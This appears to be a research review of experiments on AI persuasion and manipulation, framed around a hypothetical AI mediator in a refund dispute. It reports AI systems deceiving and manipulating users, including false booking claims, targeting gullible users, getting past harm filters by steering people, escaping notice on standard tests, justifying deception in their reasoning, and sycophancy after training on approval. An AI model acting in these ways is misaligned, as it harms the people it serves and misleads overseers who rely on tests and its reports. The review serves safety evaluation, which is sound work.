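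Another experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the AI argued for a false conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that a separate model rated as clearly false fell from about 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6. When it argued against a conspiracy theory, its effect was 11 points, not reliably different from before.

The remaining 4.6 points are still concerning. Some of them may come from the false claims that got through, but an AI can also make a false theory look better by choosing true facts that suit it. A mediator could mislead the buyer of the jersey in the same way, by telling her accurately that many refund claims fail and leaving out that claims with a photograph of the listing usually succeed. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

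These results complicate the idea of rational persuasion, because people reason from an invented claim in the same way as from a true one. When an experiment shows that factual claims changed people's minds, we still need to know whether the claims were true and whether the AI left out something that mattered.

### What happens when developers select for persuasion

Most companies would not instruct a system to lie for a good cause, but they might reward it for changing minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence here on how selecting for persuasion affects accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. Many of the positions were contested, so this was not a trial of persuasion for widely accepted causes.

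The researchers randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and asks about a person's experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will exploit individual weaknesses.

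The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models that anyone can download, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell further when one version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

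The errors were a side effect, since nobody had asked for them and the objective did not measure them. It is less clear whether they helped the system persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became somewhat less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This suggests that the errors were a by-product of producing so many claims, and that people might have changed their minds just as much if every claim had been true.

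The test with made-up information is weak, however, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments had a larger difference in accuracy, which mattered a lot when the conclusion was false. Together, these results suggest that falsehoods are a side effect when an AI argues for something true, but a means to its goal when it argues for something false. If so, a developer with a sound cause could insist on accuracy and lose little persuasive power, which would make an inaccurate system hard to excuse.

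A mediator often does not know whether the buyer misread the listing. If she did, the mediator can show her the listing. If she did not, and the developer still wants her signature, only false or selective information will persuade her that she was wrong.

### Getting people to sign and give

Many good causes need people to act as well as change their beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with one on a neutral topic.

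The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. The most effective strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, which included stirring up emotions, warning people that they would regret doing nothing, and telling them what kind of person they are. The last of these resembles the mediator's remark that someone so reasonable would surely not fight over a jersey.

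The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts can be the best way to change what people think, while pressure can still be more effective at getting them to sign. The encouraging result about conspiracy theories therefore may not extend to mediation.

The AI loses a fairly modest share of its persuasive effect by being honest. If a developer allowed it only to give information about the issue, it would keep about two-thirds of the effect of the most persuasive strategy. Helping someone make a plan would keep about nine-tenths, and seems harmless if the person already wants to sign the petition. The AI increased signing mainly among people who had supported the petition beforehand. For them, its help may have been roughly like a friend's reminder to post a letter. The same help is more troubling when a mediator offers it to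 a buyer who hasn't decided whether she wants the deal.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation with a canvasser, a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, or a neutral conversation with an AI, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude by about 21 pence.

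The model was told to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which on its face is rational persuasion for a cause that few people oppose. But the people who talked to the AI also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, getting them to commit step by step and making them think they would regret not giving. The researchers point out that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Since the AI used only one set of instructions, the trial can't separate the effect of its facts from that of everything else it wrote.

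In earlier experiments in the same series, Hackenburg and colleagues set AI models against several groups of people, including champion debaters, in arguments about political issues. The AI won. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If the same holds for donations, the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from how much it could write. Long replies packed with claims may leave a person less chance to examine each one, even though writing at length is not a trick.

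We also can't rely on people to notice errors. In the arguments about political issues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was associated about as strongly with false claims as with true ones. A charity would therefore learn very little by asking its donors whether the AI had been honest, and would have to check the claims itself.

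The trial's "anticipated regret" is a persuasion technique, not a measure of whether donors later wished they had kept the money. The closest thing to that measure is a follow-up about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than anyone else. Lasting enthusiasm for the charity would probably have shown up here, but its absence doesn't mean that people regretted their first donation, since someone can be glad to have given once and feel no need to give again.

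The AI's effect on political opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This limits the harm that one conversation can do to a person's beliefs, but a donation or a settlement remains in effect after the feeling that produced it has faded. Someone who signs away a refund is still bound by the agreement when the argument for it no longer seems convincing.

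The participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the donation trial, they rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Some may have given partly because they thought a person who cared about children was asking, and for them the conversation relied on a false impression even if every fact in it was true. Telling half of the participants that they were talking to an AI would show how much money depended on that impression. Thinking the AI is human seems to matter very little when it argues against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues cite a study by Boissin and others in which belief fell by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

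### Rearranging what people see

A system can also change people's feelings without arguing with them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans on X. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to score political posts in their feeds on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features further down the feed. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts at random positions.

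In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, with changes to their feeds starting after three days. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer of these posts ended up about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare this with the change in American opinion over roughly three years. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of the posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad. These differences in emotion had disappeared in the survey after the experiment.

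Most people would probably welcome less hatred between voters. But the extension changed participants' feelings by changing which posts they saw, and gave them no reasons to examine. About 74% reported afterwards noticing no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Susser and colleagues call influence covert if people cannot easily notice it, but consider it manipulation only if it also exploits a weakness in how people decide.

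A defender of the method can argue that X's own ranking also influences people without their noticing, so the choice is between two hidden influences. This justifies some change to the feed, but not keeping the change secret from users. The argument is stronger here than it was for the mediator that has to mention one option first, because the original feed may already have been making people angrier. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, and a feed that favours engagement will tend to show more of them.

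The content of the posts also matters. An insult from a member of one's own party reveals little about the other side, and removing it may correct a distorted picture. But if a post truthfully reports that a politician from the other party refuses to accept an election result, removing it may make readers warmer towards that party by leaving them less informed. The study measured warmth, so we can't tell which happened more often. A follow-up could ask participants what share of the other party supports political violence and compare their answers with surveys of that party. If people with the calmer feed guessed more accurately, the change would have improved their judgement of the other party as well as their feelings towards it.

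Participants gave informed consent, installed the extension themselves and received $20 for completing the study. The researchers told them only the essentials about its purpose, because people who know what researchers are looking for may change their answers. Participants thus consented to the study as a whole without being told the means. This seems acceptable for a ten-day study that people can leave by removing the extension. A platform that made the same change permanent for everyone could not rely on that consent.

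### Experiments on people who have not agreed

r/changemyview is a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". In 2025, it became known that a team from the University of Zurich had tested AI persuasion there with accounts that did not reveal that an AI was writing. The aim was valuable, since nobody can protect people from AI persuasion without knowing how well it works. And the posters had asked for counter-arguments.

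They had asked other users, though, and had not volunteered for an experiment. Readers of such a forum also treat comments partly as testimony. A comment that begins "as a nurse" gives them a reason to believe it only if a nurse wrote it. An undisclosed AI account can therefore mislead readers about who is speaking even when its arguments are good, and can make them doubt real nurses who comment later.

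The main defence of secrecy in this research is that people behave differently when they know about an experiment, so an open study would reveal little about ordinary life. The other trials weaken this defence but do not refute it. Telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. But those participants were paid to stay and read, whereas forum users who saw a label might ignore the comment. Measuring how often that happens requires observing a real forum.

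Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who already used the platform and asked their permission before changing anything. A study of r/changemyview could do the same by inviting its regular users to take part over several months and telling them that some replies to their posts would come from an AI. They would not be told which ones. Other readers of the thread would not be covered by this agreement, so the moderators would need to notify them.

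Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, avoided the problem by using discussions posted on the forum before 2016. They had three language models write replies and compared these with the human comments that had earned a delta. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often beginning with "I understand your perspective". In the successful human comments, such expressions were among the rarest of the nine kinds of social signal the researchers looked for. In 83% of comparisons, paid readers judged the model's reply more likely than the human comment to change the poster's view.

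The posters never saw these replies, so nobody knows whether the replies would have changed their minds. The readers' judgement is a weak substitute, because people who did change a poster's view mostly didn't use the phrases that the models used constantly. In the report's terms, the study measures a propensity to build rapport but provides little evidence of its efficacy. The conspiracy experiments suggest that rapport adds little when people are weighing evidence. If so, a developer could tell a model to stop professing understanding with almost no loss of persuasiveness. Rapport may matter more in mediation, because an angry person sometimes has to feel heard before she will read anything else.

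### What approval can show

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes a proposal to judge AI systems that influence behaviour by the principles of the Belmont Report, an American document on the ethics of research with human participants. Among other things, these systems should respect people's autonomy and bring benefits that outweigh the risks. The principles are a sensible start, but they do not specify how much influence is too much. One way to find out is to ask the people concerned.

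The trials show why it is a problem to ask people right after a conversation whether they would have agreed to it. At that point, people rated an AI that had misled them more highly than one that had argued against the conspiracy. People who had read false claims also felt that they had learned something. Their approval partly results from the influence they are judging. A better survey would show them the AI's instructions and a transcript with the false claims marked before asking whether they would have agreed.

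People may also approve of a method only because they like the cause. Someone who supports nuclear disarmament may see nothing wrong with an AI that warns people they will regret not signing a petition for it. Researchers could check this by describing the same conversation to two groups, using a petition that the first group supports and one that the second opposes. If far more people in the first group accepted the conversation, the survey would mostly have measured support for disarmament.

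## Training and simulation studies: which means models adopt

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a story about an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each draft is a good idea. The assistant learns from positive feedback, which it gets whenever the user sends a draft. Users send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous, for instance by warning that Julia may take offence if she hears about the earlier plans with Kevin, so the assistant learns to give more and more advice of this kind. Years later, many people have become secretive and easily offended, and the company regrets not asking users how they felt about their email.

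In a companion story, governments use mediation software to negotiate treaties, and the software learns to increase its own use. It keeps settling small disputes, which pleases the officials involved, but the agreements become so complicated that no government can manage its foreign affairs without the software. Trade declines and wars become more common.

Both stories are fiction, and both assume that ordinary training would find such means, which a sceptic would question. Researchers can test this assumption without human participants by training a model on a chosen reward, or giving it a goal, and recording what it does to simulated people. Such studies can show which means a model learns or chooses, but not whether those means would work on a real person or harm one.

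### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came close to building the email assistant. They repeated a simple loop:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The conversations that users liked most get a thumbs-up, and those they liked least get a thumbs-down.
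3. A training algorithm makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.
4. The updated model goes back to the first step.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Conversations lasted one or two turns, in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
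|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Advice that led them to take the risk and enjoy it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Strong agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

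The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The researchers got similar results with Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues designed the settings so that harmful replies would get better ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real feedback rewards harm. It shows that when feedback does, a basic training method can lead a model to give harmful replies despite earlier safety training. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic. The booking setting is more plausible, because almost any customer who can't see the error will be pleased to hear that the booking went through. It is also the closest to the jersey dispute, where the buyer can't see what the seller has told the mediator.

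In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to the others. Most of the 2% had backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the researchers removed these hints.

This kind of targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 100 random conversations will see two of them on average, and has about a 13% chance of seeing none. If an AI mediator misled only the 2% of buyers most afraid of conflict, the overall regret rate would rise by at most two percentage points, which a platform might attribute to chance.

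### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and reject harmful ones before the model could learn from them. They tried a general question about harm, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers will discover a false booking by the time they reach the airport, but they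 may never suspect that the remark about the weather was manipulative.

A filter on a mediator could have the same effect. If the filter rejected every invented deadline, training might favour messages that keep the buyer from looking at the listing again, and each could be true and polite.

Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as before on tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the safeguard was working. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually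 don't have.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. This paternalistic defence of manipulation appeared even though the training had not included any written reasoning. A model's stated reasons may differ from what produces its reply, so we can't conclude that the model meant well but was mistaken. Either way, a developer should not take a caring explanation in a mediator's reasoning as evidence that the mediator is treating people well.

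The study covers only short conversations. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. We therefore know little about manipulation that builds up slowly, which a mediator would have more opportunity to use.

### The GPT-4o update

Rewarding models for approval has also affected real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT three days after finishing its release on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

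The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and because the company made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. It is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment by Williams and colleagues, but it answers the objection that the experiment's simulated users might reward flattery when real users would not. OpenAI says that real users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

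OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The company thus relied on misleading signs of approval both in training the model and in deciding to release it. A developer would make the same mistake by training a mediator to get agreements and then judging it by its agreement rate.

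OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### How much harmful conduct adds to the score

A developer who forbids harmful means gives up whatever reward they bring in, so there is little excuse for allowing them when that reward is small. In 2023, Pan and colleagues created a way to study this tradeoff with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games containing over 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player chooses an action from a list, and labels show how many points it earns and what harm it does.

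The benchmark scores harmful conduct in three ways. *Ethical violations* are actions that break moral rules, such as those against deception, manipulation and stealing. *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off. *Power* adds up the player's money, physical power, social influence and influence over others' well-being.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared several players on ten of the games. Apart from the points, the scores are relative to a player that chooses at random, which scores 100:

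| Player | Game points | All violations | Manipulation | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 167 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 105 | 106 |

Training for points more than doubled the score and raised manipulation by two-thirds. But the penalty removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and cost only 7% of the points, so most of the harmful conduct was not necessary for success. (A player who gets further in a story also has more chances to do harm, but this can't be the main explanation, because the penalised player scored nearly as well.)

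Mujtaba and colleagues' own method adjusts the trained player's choices during the game, without retraining it, using a separate model that predicts which actions are harmful. When this model had half the influence over each choice, manipulation could fall to 84, below the random player's level, but the player earned only about 16 points. Training a player to avoid harm seems to have lowered its score much less than restraining one that had learned without a penalty.

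These results provide little evidence about today's language models. The players in the table were small programs trained separately on each game. The researchers also tried Llama 2, a language model from 2023, but it earned only 12.8 points, barely more than random choice, so its play can't show which means lead to success. The games are also fiction, and their writers decided when villainy would be rewarded.

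El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and more familiar tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each one, 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the version most readers preferred. The models had instructions to be truthful. GPT-4o then checked their texts for false or misleading claims:

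| Model and task | Gain in win rate over the untrained model, in points | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama, sales | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Llama, elections | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama, social media | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases and less common in the sixth, although they remained fairly rare. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the readers' comments, changed the rate of false claims in the same direction in each case.

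Falsehood and success did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won barely more often, whereas Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is based on only three versions of a model. Their study is good evidence that training on approval can make a model less truthful, even one instructed to tell the truth, but much weaker evidence that the falsehoods won readers' approval.

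The researchers also tested one trained model with real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. So what worked on simulated customers also worked to some extent on real ones, but this doesn't show that anyone believed a false claim or regretted buying a product.

### Knowing a listener's weaknesses

A model may also use bad means without new training, just because someone gives it a goal. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 472 harmful persuasion tasks, such as financial scams. It also used 100 *ethically neutral* tasks to see what models do in pursuit of a legitimate goal. GPT-4o played the listener, and each conversation ended when the listener agreed or after 15 turns.

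Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the persuader on each of 15 unethical strategies, giving 0 if the strategy was absent, 1 if its use was unclear and 2 if it was clearly present. Human reviewers found 92.6% of these judgements accurate.

Four of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also talked to listeners with five different personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious and resilient. In half of the comparison, the persuader knew about the listener's weaknesses, and in the other half it did not. On the neutral tasks, all four used more unethical strategies when they knew. The paper gives these examples:

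| Model and strategy, on neutral tasks | Weaknesses unknown | Weaknesses known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, manipulative emotional appeals | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guilt-tripping | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manipulative emotional appeals | 0.47 | 1.07 |

These are large increases on a scale with a maximum of 2. If the judge had given only zeros and twos, Claude's emotional appeals would have gone from about two-thirds of conversations to nearly nine-tenths. But these are some of the most striking results, and most strategies were much rarer. GPT-4o's average score for unethical strategies on neutral tasks was only 0.24 when it had no added pressure or incentive to succeed. Deception, one of the most common strategies in the harmful tasks, was far less common in the neutral ones.

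Telling GPT-4o that it was under pressure, such as a time limit or a penalty for failure, raised its average from 0.24 to 0.29. With conflict-averse listeners, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.32. Telling it that it would benefit from success made almost no difference. Knowing about a weakness could thus have a larger effect than pressure to succeed.

A persuader who knows that someone is anxious has a good reason to mention that anxiety. The judge had to distinguish reassurance from exploitation, but the same sentence can be either, as when a mediator calms an angry buyer. Some of the increase may therefore reflect ordinary tact, though tact is a less likely explanation for guilt-tripping.

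Liu and colleagues left out goals that are clearly good, such as giving to charity, because they thought the simulated listener would agree too easily for the persuader to need any strategy. That seems right for a small donation to a popular cause, but in mediation both parties may want a settlement and still strongly resist the terms. A dispute over a refund may therefore resemble the neutral tasks more than an appeal for charity, even though most people would approve of settling it.

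Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in the ones it accepted, so refusing bad goals doesn't guarantee good means. An AI mediator has a good goal and nothing to refuse, so its developer couldn't learn how it treats people by counting refusals.

All eight models are now old, but Liu and colleagues have published their tasks and code, so researchers could repeat the comparison on current models. *CogManip* (2026) offers a newer benchmark for manipulation in longer conversations.

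### Training on agreement itself

None of the models discussed so far learned from a reward for agreement between two people. In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mediator with a very similar reward. They collected 972 real cases from published books on mediation and used language models to turn them into dialogues. Their mediator has one part that picks a strategy and another that writes the message. They trained the mediator on the dialogues, then trained the strategy part further in simulated disputes. Language models played the parties in these disputes, and the reward was based on an AI judge's assessment of the mediation.

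The mediator can choose from 11 strategies, most of them taken from Chinese manuals for human mediators. It can ask what happened, explain the law or offer practical help. It can also tell a party that he is "a sensible and reasonable person", or use "strategic ambiguity", such as telling one member of a young couple that "there's no need to dwell on who's right or wrong". Calling a party reasonable resembles telling the buyer that someone so reasonable would surely not fight over a jersey. Strategic ambiguity could end a pointless quarrel, but it could also persuade someone to drop a sound complaint.

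Wei and colleagues measure the number of turns, the share of disputes resolved, the final reward and a score they call *mean attribute difference*:

MAD = average over cases of [sum over parties of (final state − initial state) / number of parties]

The state is the party's position on a four-step scale of progress towards resolving the dispute. If the buyer moves up three steps and the seller one, the case scores 2. Unlike a settlement rate, this shows who has moved. But the score is the same whether the buyer moved because she understood a good trade or because she forgot about the photograph. None of the four measures counts false statements or later regret, so they can't show whether training on progress makes a mediator more manipulative.

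The dialogues could help answer this because Wei and colleagues required each one to keep to the recorded facts of the case. Researchers could identify the parties with sound complaints and compare how often the mediator used ambiguity on them before and after the reward training. If the mediator's use of ambiguity rose as much for them as for mistaken parties, the training would be rewarding calm over fairness.

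Other developers do not reward their models for getting people to agree. The mediator in *CC-Mediation* (2026) learns by imitating examples of when to speak (after roughly one turn in ten) and what to say. This training does not reward it for discovering new manipulative tactics, though it will copy any bad habits in the examples.

Instructions can also reduce conflict without further training. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) tested a prompt based on a method of discussing conflicts through feelings and needs. More conversations calmed down when the simulated users were moderately resistant. When users were highly resistant, fewer conversations escalated, but most of those that avoided escalation stalled instead of calming down. A developer who rewarded only de-escalation would count the stalled conversations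 as failures, although some of those users may have had good reason to stay upset.

### How far the results on approval carry over

A reward for agreement has the same basic weakness as a reward for approval, because both depend on how people respond after the model has influenced them. Training on agreement could therefore also teach a model to mislead people.

An AI mediator may use different tricks from a chatbot. A chatbot can win approval by taking an angry user's side, as GPT-4o sometimes did. But a mediator needs the buyer and the seller to accept the same terms, and taking the buyer's side may lose the seller, so simple flattery is less useful.

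Having two parties creates another problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one soothing message in five gets an accommodating buyer to drop a demand, but only one in twenty works on a stubborn seller. Training will then favour working on the buyer, even if the seller sent the wrong jersey. In this case, the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed would move money from people who give way easily to people who don't, while the agreement rate remained high.

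Researchers could test this with existing methods by training two copies of a model on the same simulated disputes, rewarding one for signatures and the other for endorsed agreements. Only some of the disputes should allow a good honest trade, because a false deadline is most useful where honest proposals fail. They could then count the invented deadlines and the sound complaints abandoned in each copy's conversations, with separate counts for accommodating and stubborn parties.

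## Testing a system before release

A developer can count the false deadlines that a mediator sends to simulated buyers, but needs human participants to find out whether those deadlines work. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted manipulative messages and measured their effect on people in the same experiments. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, in nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. None of the experiments involved mediation, but much of the method would carry over.

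### Two sets of instructions and a pack of cards

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between a stronger food supplement and a gentler one.

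The researchers then split the participants at random into three groups of about the same size. The first group talked to Gemini, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one side using specific manipulative tactics. The second group also talked to Gemini, which had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group turned over cards that argued for one side. The second setup is the closest to a mediator's, because a mediator's developer also gives the model a goal and tells it to behave well.

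After at least five exchanges with Gemini, or after the cards, people gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake bonus money on their chosen mix of funds, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

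People who already leaned towards the side that Gemini or the cards argued for could only strengthen their view. For this to count, they had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who leaned the other way could change sides. The percentages below follow from the researchers' counts:

| Subject and change | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
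|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini was more persuasive than the cards about both finance and policy. In finance, about 60% of the people who talked to either version of Gemini staked bonus money on their investments, compared with 52% of those who saw cards. In policy, about 40% signed a petition supporting the position Gemini argued for, compared with 34%. Donations did not differ reliably.

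On health, Gemini given only a goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive, perhaps because its built-in safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users. A developer who had tested only one subject would therefore have been misled about the other two.

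Results in India also differed reliably from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is a good reason to test there, because people in India responded differently to the whole exercise. But the comparisons pooled people who talked to Gemini with those who saw cards, and the policies discussed differed by country, so they don't show that AI manipulation works better or worse in India. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health even though those views strengthened less often, so it also matters whether a test measures beliefs or actions.

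### Counting tactics and measuring influence

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues in Gemini's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against a group, making them doubt their sources, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model checked every reply in the policy experiments for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a goal.

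Gemini evidently used these cues despite being told not to deceive anyone. Even a model that obeyed that instruction could use some of them, since it can make someone feel guilty or afraid without saying anything false. The cues appeared in 8.8% of replies, but the share of conversations containing one may be much larger. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because a model that has used fear once is likely to use it again in the same conversation.

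In the policy experiments, more than three times as many of Gemini's replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to manipulate, but its effect on people was about the same. The share of people who changed sides was about 3 percentage points higher, which could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of nearly 10, so we can't conclude that the extra manipulation had no effect.

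Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemini on 12 measures of belief and action across all three subjects. Nine showed no reliable difference. In the other three, one in finance and two in health, the version instructed to manipulate had more effect. The judge did not count cues in finance or health, so nobody knows whether the cues were responsible. The gap in health is large, though, with 55% changing sides with the instructed version and 41% with the other, so the study is not evidence that manipulation doesn't work.

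People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or do what Gemini was steering them toward. Attacks on a group and doubts cast on people's sources were associated with more change. Gemini may have used fear mostly on people who were already resisting, so the results don't show that frightening people backfires. A mediator that invented deadlines only for the most stubborn sellers would produce the same pattern, even if the deadlines persuaded some of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations included the cue.

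A developer therefore needs to count cues, which finds attempts that fail, and to measure influence, which finds effects that no cue would reveal, such as the effects of leaving something out. But measuring influence also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. Gemini's advantage over the cards, for example, may have come largely from answering questions.

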